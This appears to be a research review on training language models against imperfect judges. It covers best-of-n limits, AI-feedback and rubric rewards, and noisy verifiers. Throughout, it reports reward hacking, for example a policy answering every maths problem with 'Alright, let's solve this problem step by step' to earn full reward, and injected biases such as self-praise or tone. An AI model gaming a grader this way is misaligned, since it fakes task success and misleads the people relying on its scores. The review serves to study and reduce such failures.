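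The ceiling on the gain rises extremely slowly with more data. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, 600 comparisons cap the gain at 3.8 standard deviations and 300,000 cap it at 5.2, so 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by 37%. Optimization is worth doing only until the divergence K reaches the logarithm in the formula, because further divergence can't raise the ceiling. Doubling the data raises that limit by only about 0.7 nats.

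Aouad and colleagues show that a simple procedure comes within a constant factor of the upper limit. It takes a set of about √(2M) answers, compares every pair and ranks them by the results. The policy then picks the highest-ranked of several relevant answers, where the number of answers it considers depends on K. The same kind of procedure works with noisy comparisons if there are enough of them, because the mistakes average out in each answer's share of wins.

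The model is much simpler than real language because it treats the quality of each answer as an independent Gaussian draw, whereas a real reward model can learn something from one essay that applies to another. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the law on real models. Their reference judge, an open reward model with 70 billion parameters, labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers that a 4-billion-parameter model had written for 1,000 prompts. They trained judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these labels. Then they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192 (8 nats), and recorded the highest average reference score reached with each judge.

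These peaks closely followed the predicted √(log M) curve, which explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest judge, 98.9% for the middle one and 97.2% for the largest. For the smallest judge, a curve proportional to √M explained 80%, and one proportional to M explained 57%.

In a second set of runs, the reference judge's labels included random mistakes, which were most likely where two answers had similar scores. These mistakes flipped 33.6% of the labels, yet the fits for best-of-n still explained 95% to 96% of the variation. For the smallest judge, a fit to plain log M did marginally better on these noisy labels. Log M and its square root are hard to tell apart because they are almost straight-line functions of each other over this range of M. Statistical tests still favoured the square root for the two larger judges with clean labels. The evidence for steeply diminishing returns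 is much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

All these fits concern only the height of each curve's peak. The theory in the same paper is more reassuring than the earlier experiments about how far quality falls after that peak.

### Why a calibrated judge would produce a plateau

The proof by Aouad and colleagues uses an ideal proxy that scores every answer at its expected quality, given all the comparisons. Optimizing against this proxy never lowers true quality. Any policy with no other information about quality has an average true quality equal to its average proxy score, so the two rise together. Both level off once the policy always picks the highest-scoring answer.

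The ideal judge still misjudges individual answers, but its scores account for the chance of error, so the top-scoring answers aren't overrated on average. In the earlier Gaussian example, a calibrated judge would replace a raw score of 4 with the expected quality, 2.

This kind of calibration is hard to achieve because it has to hold for the strange answers that a policy writes only under heavy optimization, and it depends on correct assumptions, made before seeing any comparisons, about how quality varies. Getting the overall scale of the scores right isn't enough. Gao and colleagues rescaled their judges' scores after the experiments to match a validation set, and the declines remained. Rescaling can't change the order of the answers, so a worse answer that the judge scored above a better one stays above it.

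*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact connection between calibration and decline for best-of-n. Best-of-n can get worse as n grows only if the average true quality of the possible answers to a prompt falls somewhere as proxy score rises. As n grows, only the quality of the highest-scoring answers matters. With 64 samples, about half of the chosen answers come from the top 1% of possible answers by proxy score.

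In the same analysis, quality can plateau under an imperfect judge. If quality has a maximum and the judge's independent errors follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink exactly exponentially, then above a certain point a higher score is no further evidence of quality. The quality of best-of-n answers therefore levels off above the average but below the maximum.

Gui and colleagues also measured real curves, on tasks where a program can check the answers, so their results don't depend on a reference judge. They examined 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. Declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, none of four reward models produced a statistically clear decline when it saw both the question and the answer. When the reward models saw only the answer, correctness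 with one of them peaked at the best of 4 on the harder problem set and fell six percentage points by the best of 256.

These results look much gentler than the hump-shaped curves of 2022, but the judges and tasks differ, and the optimization pressure is lower. Choosing the best of 32 answers applies 2.5 nats of pressure and choosing the best of 256 applies 4.5, compared with about 10 in the older experiment. A flaw confined to the top ten-thousandth of the judge's ranking would hardly show until the number of answers approached 10,000. Gui and colleagues accordingly advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of answers tested. Their results are much more reassuring for someone using best-of-16 than for someone planning a long training run.

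### Training against a judge until its score is nearly perfect

Besides best-of-n, Aouad and colleagues tried reweighting the answers exponentially by proxy score, which imitates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Both methods only select from the same 8,192 answers to each prompt, whereas training changes which answers the policy generates. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

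In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran such training with process reward models, which score each step of a solution, unlike ordinary reward models, which score the whole. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. They gave GRPO only the judge's scores and separately tracked the share of correct final answers.

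With the Skywork judge, the average reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. The policy had learned to write elaborate but faulty solutions. To find out how much of the reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. Before rewording, the average reward on these problems was 0.25 for the original policy and 0.64 for the trained policy. Rewording lowered the trained policy's average to 0.47, so style accounted for 43% of the increase. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it is poor evidence of better reasoning because accuracy on the training problems was near zero.

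The second judge, from the Qwen family, failed faster. Its reward reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 updates, and accuracy dropped to zero. This judge checks for mistakes, and a solution's reward was the score of its worst step. The policy ended up answering every problem with one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mathematics and therefore no mistakes.

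Accuracy did not fall steeply in either run, because the policy could solve almost none of the problems to begin with. Accuracy understates the loss in the second run, since even a failed attempt at a hard problem can contain some useful work and the repeated sentence contains none. Policies that start with more ability can lose more, as Wang's smaller policy did when it collapsed. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reference score of a policy trained on science questions fell 22 points from its peak within 600 updates.

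## What has reinforcement learning from AI feedback achieved with imperfect judges?

Developers have also used flawed judges to train models that people prefer to the original versions. The published successes began in 2022 with chat assistants and now include medical advice and research planning. In the newer experiments, though, other models often did much of the evaluating.

### AI labels in place of human ones

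Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the first large demonstration. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a chat assistant to turn down harmful requests without asking people to label harmful answers. Instead, they wrote a "constitution" of 16 short principles, one of which was to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

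Bai and colleagues trained their model in two stages. In the first, a model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, then criticized and rewrote each answer four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. Further training on the rewritten answers produced the starting policy for the second stage. That policy wrote two answers to each prompt, and another language model chose the less harmful one. The researchers combined about 183,000 of these AI comparisons with 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture and optimized the policy against it. The AI judgments therefore determined only part of the reward, and people still judged helpfulness.

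Crowdworkers who compared the models in conversation found policies trained with AI feedback less harmful than equally helpful policies trained entirely on human feedback. But the comparison favoured AI feedback, because Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained a refusal over answers that dodged the question, while the human training labels came from a period when workers had probably rewarded dodging. Some of the advantage may therefore come from a better statement of the goal rather than a better judge.

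Policies trained for too long became too harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts, or told them in stock phrases that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues reworded some principles to discourage overreaction. When the AI judge reasoned before choosing, it was usually almost certain, so they also capped the confidence in its labels at 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 99% preference implies a gap of 4.6 between two scores, and a 60% preference implies a gap of 0.4. The cap therefore discouraged the reward model from scoring one answer far above another. Without it, the policies learned to give more extreme answers.

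Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared AI and human feedback more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They had a large model, PaLM 2 L, pick the better answer in each pair, and trained a much smaller reward model to predict its choices. They trained a second reward model on human choices, then trained one policy against each reward model.

Human raters preferred Reddit post summaries from the policy trained on AI feedback to the starting policy's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human feedback. In helpful conversation, the rates were 63% and 64%. On prompts that tested for harm, raters considered 88% of the AI-feedback policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback policy and 64% for the starting policy.

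The AI-trained reward models agreed with people on 74% of pairs of summaries and 68% of pairs of helpful answers, compared with 79% and 76% for reward models trained on human choices. Evidently, a judge that disagrees with people on about a third of comparisons can still be used to train a good model. If its mistakes are scattered, they partly cancel out over thousands of answers, as in the Gaussian example, where independent errors slowed improvement without reversing it.

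Some of the improvement in summaries probably came from their greater length. The AI-feedback policy's summaries averaged 164 characters, compared with 132 for the starting policy's. When Lee and colleagues estimated how often raters would prefer the trained policy's summaries if the lengths were equal, the figure fell from 71% to 59%. The figure for human feedback also fell by 12 points, to 61%. In helpful conversation, the correction lowered the figure for AI feedback by only two points. On another dataset of human preferences, neither kind of feedback gave a meaningful improvement after the correction.

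The raters also saw slightly cleaned-up summaries. Policies trained on either kind of feedback often added stray full stops or spaces at the end, possibly because the reward models gave them higher scores. A program removed these before the evaluation.

A weak judge was enough for some improvement. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people on only 63% of pairs of summaries. When the researchers swapped the order of the summaries, it picked the same position both times in 56% of pairs. Raters still preferred the policy trained on its labels to the starting policy 68% of the time, or 59% after the length correction. For helpful conversation, Lee and colleagues used the starting policy as its own judge, prompting it to rate answers from 1 to 10. Raters preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66% of the time.

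### Rubrics and checklists

As Lambert recounts, AI feedback began with labels for pairs of answers and later expanded to rubrics.

*Rubrics as Rewards* trained a 7-billion-parameter policy for 300 updates, with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, grading its answers against rubrics. It trained a second policy with the same judge rating answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The rubric-trained policy did up to 31% better, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with doctors' grading criteria. GPT-4o-mini also graded this test, using different criteria from those it used in training. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with known answers, the relative gain was 7%. If the second policy's accuracy were 35%, for example, that would be a gain of about 2.5 percentage points.

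Part of the medical gain came from the content of the rubrics. In a separate experiment that trained policies on HealthBench prompts, rating without a rubric produced a score of 23.9%. Rubrics that a model wrote without seeing a reference answer raised the score to 32.0%, and rubrics based on reference answers raised it to 35.9%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore needed no reference answer.

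A checklist is a simpler kind of rubric, made up of yes-or-no questions about whether an answer follows the instructions. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated checklists for 130,000 real user requests. The 7-billion-parameter policy wrote two answers to each request, and a 72-billion-parameter model scored both on every item. Small programs helped check requirements such as including a particular word. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most on at least one item and trained the policy on them with DPO.

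On IFEval, where programs check whether answers follow formatting instructions, the share of prompts for which the model followed every instruction rose from 75.0% to 77.3% under lenient checking and from 72.5% to 72.6% under strict checking. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that slight differences on this benchmark are probably noise. Gains were larger where models did the grading. On InFoBench, another instruction-following test, the share of requirements met rose from 78.1% to 84.1%.

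In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a 30-billion-parameter model at Meta to write research plans, a task where even experts may disagree. Another model extracted research goals and ten-item rubrics from published papers, and a frozen copy of the starting policy graded the plans. The judge was no more capable than the policy, but it had the rubric, which the policy never saw. This helps because checking whether a plan controls for a particular confounder is easier than thinking of it unprompted.

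Twenty-five machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 research goals. They preferred the trained policy's plans in 70% of comparisons, and its average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. Its plans did best on meeting the stated requirements, where experts preferred them 77% of the time. But experts preferred them only 44% of the time on clarity and 36% on feasibility, because the plans had become more complicated.

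The complexity matches a known weakness of the judge. During training, the judge's scores for efficient use of money and effort rose, while those from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model used as the reference judge, fell. The policy therefore got worse on this aspect of quality even though the plans improved overall.

### Which gains have people or exact checks confirmed?

The table separates gains that people or programs measured from those that only models measured. The figures aren't comparable between rows, because the tasks and baselines differ.

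| Work | Training judge | Optimization | Gains confirmed by people or exact checks | Gains confirmed only by models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Reward model trained on AI labels for harm and human labels for helpfulness | Reinforcement learning on a pool of about 1.3 million prompts | Crowdworkers: less harmful than equally helpful policies trained on human feedback | Not needed for the main result |
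| Lee and colleagues | Reward model trained on AI labels | 8 passes through the prompts, with a KL penalty | Raters: preferred to the starting policy 71% of the time for summaries (59% at equal length) and 63% for helpful conversation (61%); harmless answers up from 64% to 88% | Not needed for the main result |
| *Rubrics as Rewards* | GPT-4o-mini with rubrics | 300 updates | Answer key, GPQA-Diamond: 7% better than training without rubrics (relative) | HealthBench: up to 31% better than training without rubrics (relative) |
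| Viswanathan and colleagues | 72-billion-parameter model with checklists, plus programs | 2 passes through fixed pairs of answers | Programs, IFEval: up 2.3 points (lenient) or 0.1 (strict) | InFoBench: up 6.0 points |
| Goel and colleagues | Frozen copy of the starting policy with rubrics | 100 updates, no KL penalty | Experts: preferred to the starting policy in 70% of comparisons | Medical and other scientific plans: up 12% to 22% (relative) |

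The human evidence is strongest for chat, summaries and machine-learning plans. The evidence for medical research plans is weaker because it comes only from a jury of three leading models. On the machine-learning plans, such a jury's majority verdict agreed only modestly with the experts', at 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Averages over many plans can still show real progress if the jury's errors are random, but not if training has favoured features that all the models overrate.

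Viswanathan and colleagues' comparison runs show why the distinction matters. They trained the same policy with the Skywork reward model instead of checklists. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a model compares its answers with GPT-4's, rose from 33.5% to 44.8%. On IFEval, the share of prompts for which it followed every instruction fell from 72.5% to 68.0% under strict checking. That share rose slightly, to 75.8%, under lenient checking, which tidies the answers first, so much of the loss came from small departures from the required format. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would have missed this loss.

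All five works describe research experiments, not the full training of a commercial product. Developers of released models also use the method. For example, Goel and colleagues cite the team behind the Kimi chat models for using rubrics to train writing. But a released model goes through many stages of training, so we can't tell from its final benchmark scores how much an AI judge contributed.

### Why didn't these runs collapse?

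Most of the policies could already write decent answers. Bai and colleagues included their first stage partly so that the policy would have less to discover during reinforcement learning. Goel and colleagues suggest that their training drew out a planning ability the model already had. A competent policy mostly gives the judge sensible answers to compare, and judges are more reliable on these than on the strange answers that appear under heavy optimization.

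A weak starting policy can still improve. When Goel and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, its score for research plans rose from 4.9 to 18.5. The policy only has to produce a better answer occasionally for training to reinforce. The policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained on competition mathematics almost never produced one.

Several of the runs were also short. Goel and colleagues used the policy from update 100 because the reference judge's scores began to diverge from the training judge's at around update 120. The checklist run lasted only about 100 updates and used answers that the starting policy had written in advance, so the judge never scored anything the policy wrote during training.

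But a short run can't be the whole explanation. Lee and colleagues trained on roughly 117,000 Reddit posts eight times in batches of 128, or about 7,300 updates. They used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05. To choose the final checkpoint, they picked four candidates with high rewards, had a language model compare each with the starting policy, and read a dozen examples themselves.

The judge's extra information probably helped in the rubric experiments. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes over-optimization to judges that can't distinguish excellent answers from great ones, and reports that rubrics designed to draw this distinction substantially reduce over-optimization. Exact checks can also add information. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes an experiment in which combining exact checks for closed questions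 with rubrics for open ones worked better than either alone.

Another explanation is fresh feedback, since a reward model trained on older answers can become outdated. Lee and colleagues tested an alternative in which a language model scores each new answer directly. Raters preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time, or 56% after the length correction, over those from a policy whose reward model had learned from the same judge's labels. The improvement might also come from removing the reward model, which copies the judge imperfectly. The judge itself stayed the same throughout.

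In most of these projects, the developers also corrected problems along the way. Viswanathan and colleagues noticed that early policies sometimes described an answer in general terms instead of giving it, so they added to every checklist a requirement that the answer address the request directly. Goel and colleagues saw plans getting much longer and limited them to 750 words. They also found their judge too lenient and made it list a plan's weaknesses before scoring. These repairs resemble the revisions studied by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who showed that a person can keep gaining if the objective is revised. The published successes are therefore evidence about imperfect judges overseen by attentive developers, who could fix only the problems they noticed.

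### Does training search for the judge's mistakes?

An argument by Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, suggests a more general reason why flawed judges can work. Policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO and the algorithm that Lee and colleagues used, reinforce answers the policy has written rather than searching all possible answers for the highest score.

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning reinforces whatever behaviour led to reward, but doesn't make the model care about reward for its own sake. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. For example, a reward optimizer would take the reward for eating pizza and leave the pizza uneaten. Turner doesn't expect policy-gradient training to produce such agents.

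If he is right, a judge only has to be correct about the kinds of answers that the policy writes during training. This makes rare exploits much less dangerous than in theory. For the ideal optimizer considered earlier, an exploit that starts at one in a million takes over at a beta of 13.8, only twice the 6.9 needed for an exploit that starts at one in a thousand. But in the simplest form of policy-gradient training, where each answer has its own adjustable parameter, the rarer exploit takes about a thousand times as long to spread. A language model's parameters affect many answers at once, so real exploits can spread faster or slower.

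Others dispute how widely Turner's claim applies. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, recounts the pseudonymous writer gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. But this dispute is about what a trained model pursues, and a policy can exploit a judge without pursuing reward. For example, if a judge gives slightly higher scores to summaries with an extra full stop, training makes extra full stops more common.

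Once the policy writes an exploit, the algorithm can reinforce it strongly. Suppose GRPO samples sixteen answers, and the judge gives fifteen of them the same score and overrates the other. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the exploit an advantage of about +3.9 and each of the others about −0.26. Because of the division, these numbers are the same whether the judge overrates the exploit by a whole point or a tenth of a point.

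Longer runs also give the policy more chances to write an exploit. Lee and colleagues' summarization run sampled about 930,000 answers, so an exploit that occurs once in a million answers would have about a 60% chance of appearing at least once. A single appearance might have little lasting effect, but a more common exploit would be reinforced repeatedly.

The exploits in these experiments were all close to things the policies already wrote, such as a comforting phrase or a longer plan. Tiwari and colleagues' policy answered every problem with the same sentence, but that sentence is an ordinary way to begin a solution, so the policy only had to learn to stop there. Turner's argument is a good reason not to expect bizarre answers that the starting policy would almost never write. It is much less reassuring when the judge overrates something the policy already does. It doesn't apply to best-of-n,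 because there the user does search the answers for the highest score.

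## Which judge errors are harmless, and which does training amplify?

Lee and colleagues trained a good assistant with a reward model that disagreed with people on about a third of comparisons, while Tiwari and colleagues' policy failed completely because its judge accepted one empty sentence. The harm depends on whether something in the answer predicts the judge's mistakes. If a judge errs at random, regardless of what the answer contains, its mistakes mostly cancel out over many answers. But if it errs whenever an answer contains a certain feature, such as a confident opening, every mistake rewards that feature, and the policy can learn to produce it.

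Some judge errors are harmless even if they don't average out. If a judge scores every answer to a prompt two points too high, GRPO removes the error when it subtracts the group's average score.

### What a correct answer is worth

A pass/fail judge passes some share t of correct answers and some share f of wrong ones. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a fail earns 0, so a correct answer earns t on average and a wrong one earns f. Being correct therefore raises the expected reward by t − f, which statisticians call Youden's index. GRPO divides reward differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so a correct answer's expected advantage is (t − f)/σ higher than a wrong one's.

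The table shows this gap for a policy that is right half the time.

| Correct answers passed (t) | Wrong answers passed (f) | t − f | Gap in advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The judge with rates of 0.6 and 0.5 judges only 55% of answers correctly, but it still pushes the policy in the right direction, a tenth as hard as a perfect judge would. The judge with rates of 0.4 and 0.5 judges 45% correctly, and training against it makes wrong answers more common.

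A judge's overall accuracy can hide this difference. If 90% of a policy's answers are wrong, a judge that fails every answer is 90% accurate, but t and f are both zero, so the policy learns nothing.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a whole training run. In its model, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero whenever t − f is positive and grows towards 100% whenever it is negative. As long as t − f is positive, noise changes how fast the policy improves but not where it ends up. At a t − f of 0.5, for example, training takes roughly twice as many updates as with a perfect judge.

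### Tests with random errors

To check this, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems. They checked each solution with test programs, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. They trained for 1,410 updates without a KL penalty and repeated each condition five times. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| t | f | t − f | Problems solved after training |
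|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The policy improved even when the judge failed 70% of correct solutions, or passed 70% of wrong ones. It barely changed when the verdicts were uninformative. When they were slightly misleading (t − f = −0.1), it lost almost all its ability surprisingly fast. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing policy may write longer answers that exceed the length limit and automatically get zero, which would make the judge's errors worse.

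At the same t − f of 0.3, wrongly passing bad solutions did more damage than wrongly failing good ones. The division by σ may explain part of this. When only 13% of solutions are correct, a judge that passes 30% of the correct ones and none of the wrong ones rarely passes anything, so the scores vary little and each pass gets a large advantage. For large groups of answers, the formula gives a gap of 1.6 for this judge and 0.7 for one that passes all the correct solutions and 70% of the wrong ones. According to the theory, the second judge does better in the long run because the last errors disappear faster when the judge never fails a correct solution, but these runs were too short to show this.

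They were also too short to show whether noisy training would eventually catch up with clean training. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves that in its model it would not. The policy still improves, but its final accuracy is lower than with clean rewards, however long training lasts. The KL penalty probably explains the disagreement. Rad and colleagues also analysed training with a penalty, and there the policy settles where the reward balances the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A noisier judge weakens the reward's effect, so the policy settles closer to where it started.

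Researchers disagree about how much judge errors matter in practice. The titles of 2026 papers range from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* to *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. The answer depends partly on what kind of noise the judge produces.

### One pattern that always passes

Suppose a judge has the good rates from the earlier table, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, except that it passes any answer containing the phrase "I have checked this result". At first, only 1% of wrong answers contain the phrase, so f rises from 0.20 to just 0.208. A developer who measured the judge would find a t − f of 0.69 and expect training to go well.

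But the phrase guarantees a pass, while a correct answer without it fails one time in ten. Training therefore makes the phrase more common, which raises f. If a share s of the wrong answers contains the phrase, f is 0.2 + 0.8s. The difference t − f falls to 0.3 when half of the wrong answers contain it and to zero when seven eighths do. When all of them do, t − f is −0.1 and wrong answers displace correct ones. Accuracy may rise for a while before this happens, because the judge still fails most wrong answers that lack the phrase.

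This assumes that correct answers never contain the phrase. If they can, accuracy stops improving but doesn't collapse. Once every answer has the phrase, t and f are both 1, so all the answers in a group get the same score and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. The same judge flaw can therefore cause a plateau or a collapse, depending on whether a correct answer can also trigger it.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that moderate random noise delayed training without much effect on final performance. Systematic errors did more damage. When the judge wrongly accepted answers that were only approximately correct, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the reward, and training stalled. False positives tied to the word "Certainly" also made performance plateau, while those tied to "python" made it collapse to almost zero.

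Systematic errors did less harm when the judge rejected correct answers than when it accepted wrong ones. When the judge wrongly rejected answers in a certain format, the policy stopped using that format and then learned normally, reaching about the same reward as in clean training. Training makes wrongly accepted patterns more common, but it makes wrongly rejected ones rarer, so the judge has fewer chances to repeat the mistake.

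Systematic errors aren't always dangerous, either. The same experiments included a systematic false positive that the policy had practically no way to exploit, and it only delayed training. A judge that always gives the same wrong verdict on the same text can be as harmless as one that errs at random, if the misjudged texts share no pattern the policy can learn.

### Errors from real judges

Real judges both accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which language-model judges, including GPT-4o, passed 35% to 67% of wrong answers that began with "Let's solve this problem step by step". The policy of Tiwari and colleagues converged on almost the same sentence. Programs that compare a final answer with an answer key tend to reject correct answers, because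 they can miss one written in an unexpected form. In one dataset that Cai and colleagues discuss, 38% of the answers such a program marked wrong were correct.

Cai and colleagues trained four policies on mathematics with each kind of scorer. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Policy | Untrained | Trained with answer-checking program | Trained with language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
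| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% |

The judge improved three of the policies, though each by less than the program did, and made the Llama policy worse. This fits the evidence that false positives do more damage than false negatives, although the two scorers also differ in other ways.

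The simple rule about t − f can also fail when errors depend on format. In another test, Cai and colleagues made the reward pass 20% of wrong answers and fail 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. For every format t − f was at least 0.35, so under the rule the policy's accuracy should have risen, but it fell from 20.3% to 17.6%.

The noisy rewards still contained useful information. Cai and colleagues propose replacing each reward r with (r − f)/(t − f), where t and f are the estimated rates at which the judge passes correct and wrong answers. With rates of 0.9 and 0.2, a pass becomes 1.14 and a fail becomes −0.29, which makes the average reward 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. In the format test, this correction raised accuracy to 31.2%, and a second version that needs only the false-negative rate raised it to 31.9%. GRPO's usual normalization would have undone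 both corrections, so they had to bypass it, and the comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the damage came from the noise alone. A developer would also need to re-estimate the error rates as the policy changes, and correcting for average rates can't remove the incentive to use a pattern that always passes.

### Improvement from meaningless rewards

According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that models such as Qwen2.5-Math became substantially more accurate when trained with random or incorrect rewards. The t − f calculation doesn't account for these gains, since t − f is zero for a reward that ignores the answer and −1 for one that passes only wrong answers.

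Later work looks for the explanation in the base model, which is the model before this training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with several kinds of spurious reward, including a coin flip and a reversed verdict, and its subtitle attributes unreliable results to "data contamination." On this account, the base model had probably been trained on benchmark problems already, and the new training may only have made it better at recalling the answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* also attributes the gains to memorization and traces them to particular layers of the network.

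Contamination may not explain all of the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) trained on datasets not listed among Qwen2.5-Math's training sources. It finds that under random rewards, clipping (a standard limit on how much one update can change the policy) makes the policy's answers less varied. This alone doesn't make the answers more accurate, so the paper explains the gains with a separate model of training with rewards that don't match correctness.

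The gains don't appear everywhere, either. In Rad and colleagues' coding runs, uninformative verdicts improved a different Qwen model by only 0.6 percentage points. So when a policy improves under a doubtful judge, a developer can't conclude that the judge is adequate without checking how the same policy does with random rewards.

### Adding a known bias to a judge

With a real judge, it is hard to trace a failure to one bias because several biases act at once, nobody can observe true quality directly, and nobody knows when the policy began to exploit the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided these problems by adding a bias of their own. They call the set-up CHERRL, a controllable hacking environment for rubric-based reinforcement learning.

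One judge scores each answer against a rubric, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second judge checks only whether the answer contains a chosen feature, and adds a bonus of 0.5 if it does. A mediocre answer with the feature and a rubric score of 0.5 can beat a very good one without it that scores 0.9. Because the two scores are separate, the researchers can compare the biased total, used as the proxy score, with the clean rubric score throughout training.

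They tried four biases, each favoring a different feature: particular words (lexical), warm or reassuring phrases (tone), answers that commend themselves (self-praise), and a rigid three-part structure (format). They tested each bias on two datasets, HealthBench's medical conversations and VerInstruct's instruction-following tasks, for a total of eight settings. In all of them, the policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO, and both judges were the larger Qwen3.5-27B.

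The clean judge still has whatever biases it had before the experiment, so it measures quality imperfectly. But in a check of answers from 24 points in training, its scores differed from two of the researchers' scores by only 0.095 on average.

Wang and colleagues dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which the average proxy score exceeded the clean score by about 0.1 and the feature appeared in a substantial share of the top-scoring answers. They repeated this with twelve combinations of thresholds and took the most common result. Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. After onset, the proxy score kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell.

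The table lists the six settings in order of onset. For policies trained on medical conversations, the benchmark is HealthBench. For those trained on VerInstruct, it is IFBench, which tests instructions that programs can verify.

| Dataset and bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Untrained | Clean judge | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 | 42.8 | 47.4 | 43.2 |
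| HealthBench, lexical | 0.91 | 91 | 42.8 | 47.4 | 44.4 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 1.09 | 116 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 42.8 | 47.4 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 23.7 |

All six policies did worse than the ones trained with the clean judge. On HealthBench, the policies with lexical and tone biases gained 1.6 and 0.4 points over the untrained model, out of a possible 4.6, and the other four ended below it. On both datasets, self-praise took the longest to emerge and did the most damage.

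The worst case looks better on Arena-Hard, a benchmark where a model compares pairs of answers. The self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3 and well above the 8.5 of the policy trained with the clean judge.

### Why some biases take hold sooner

Wang and colleagues explain the onsets with an odds ratio calculated from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It divides the odds that a successful answer contains the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both. For example, if self-praise appeared in 10% of successful answers and 17% of unsuccessful ones, the ratio would be about 0.54.

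According to this account, a feature that tends to accompany good answers becomes more common along with them, even before the policy learns about the bonus, while one that tends to accompany bad answers has to overcome the pressure to do the task well. In the main runs, the three settings with the highest ratios had the three earliest onsets, and self-praise had the lowest ratios and the latest onsets.

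But six settings is a small sample, and a further test weakens the case. The researchers repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. Both times, the format bias on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the lexical bias on HealthBench, so it should have taken hold earlier. Instead it took hold much later, at step 316 versus 133 with the 0.3 bonus and step 262 versus 70 with the 1.0 bonus. The odds ratio also doesn't account for how common a feature is, and training can only reinforce a feature that sometimes appears.

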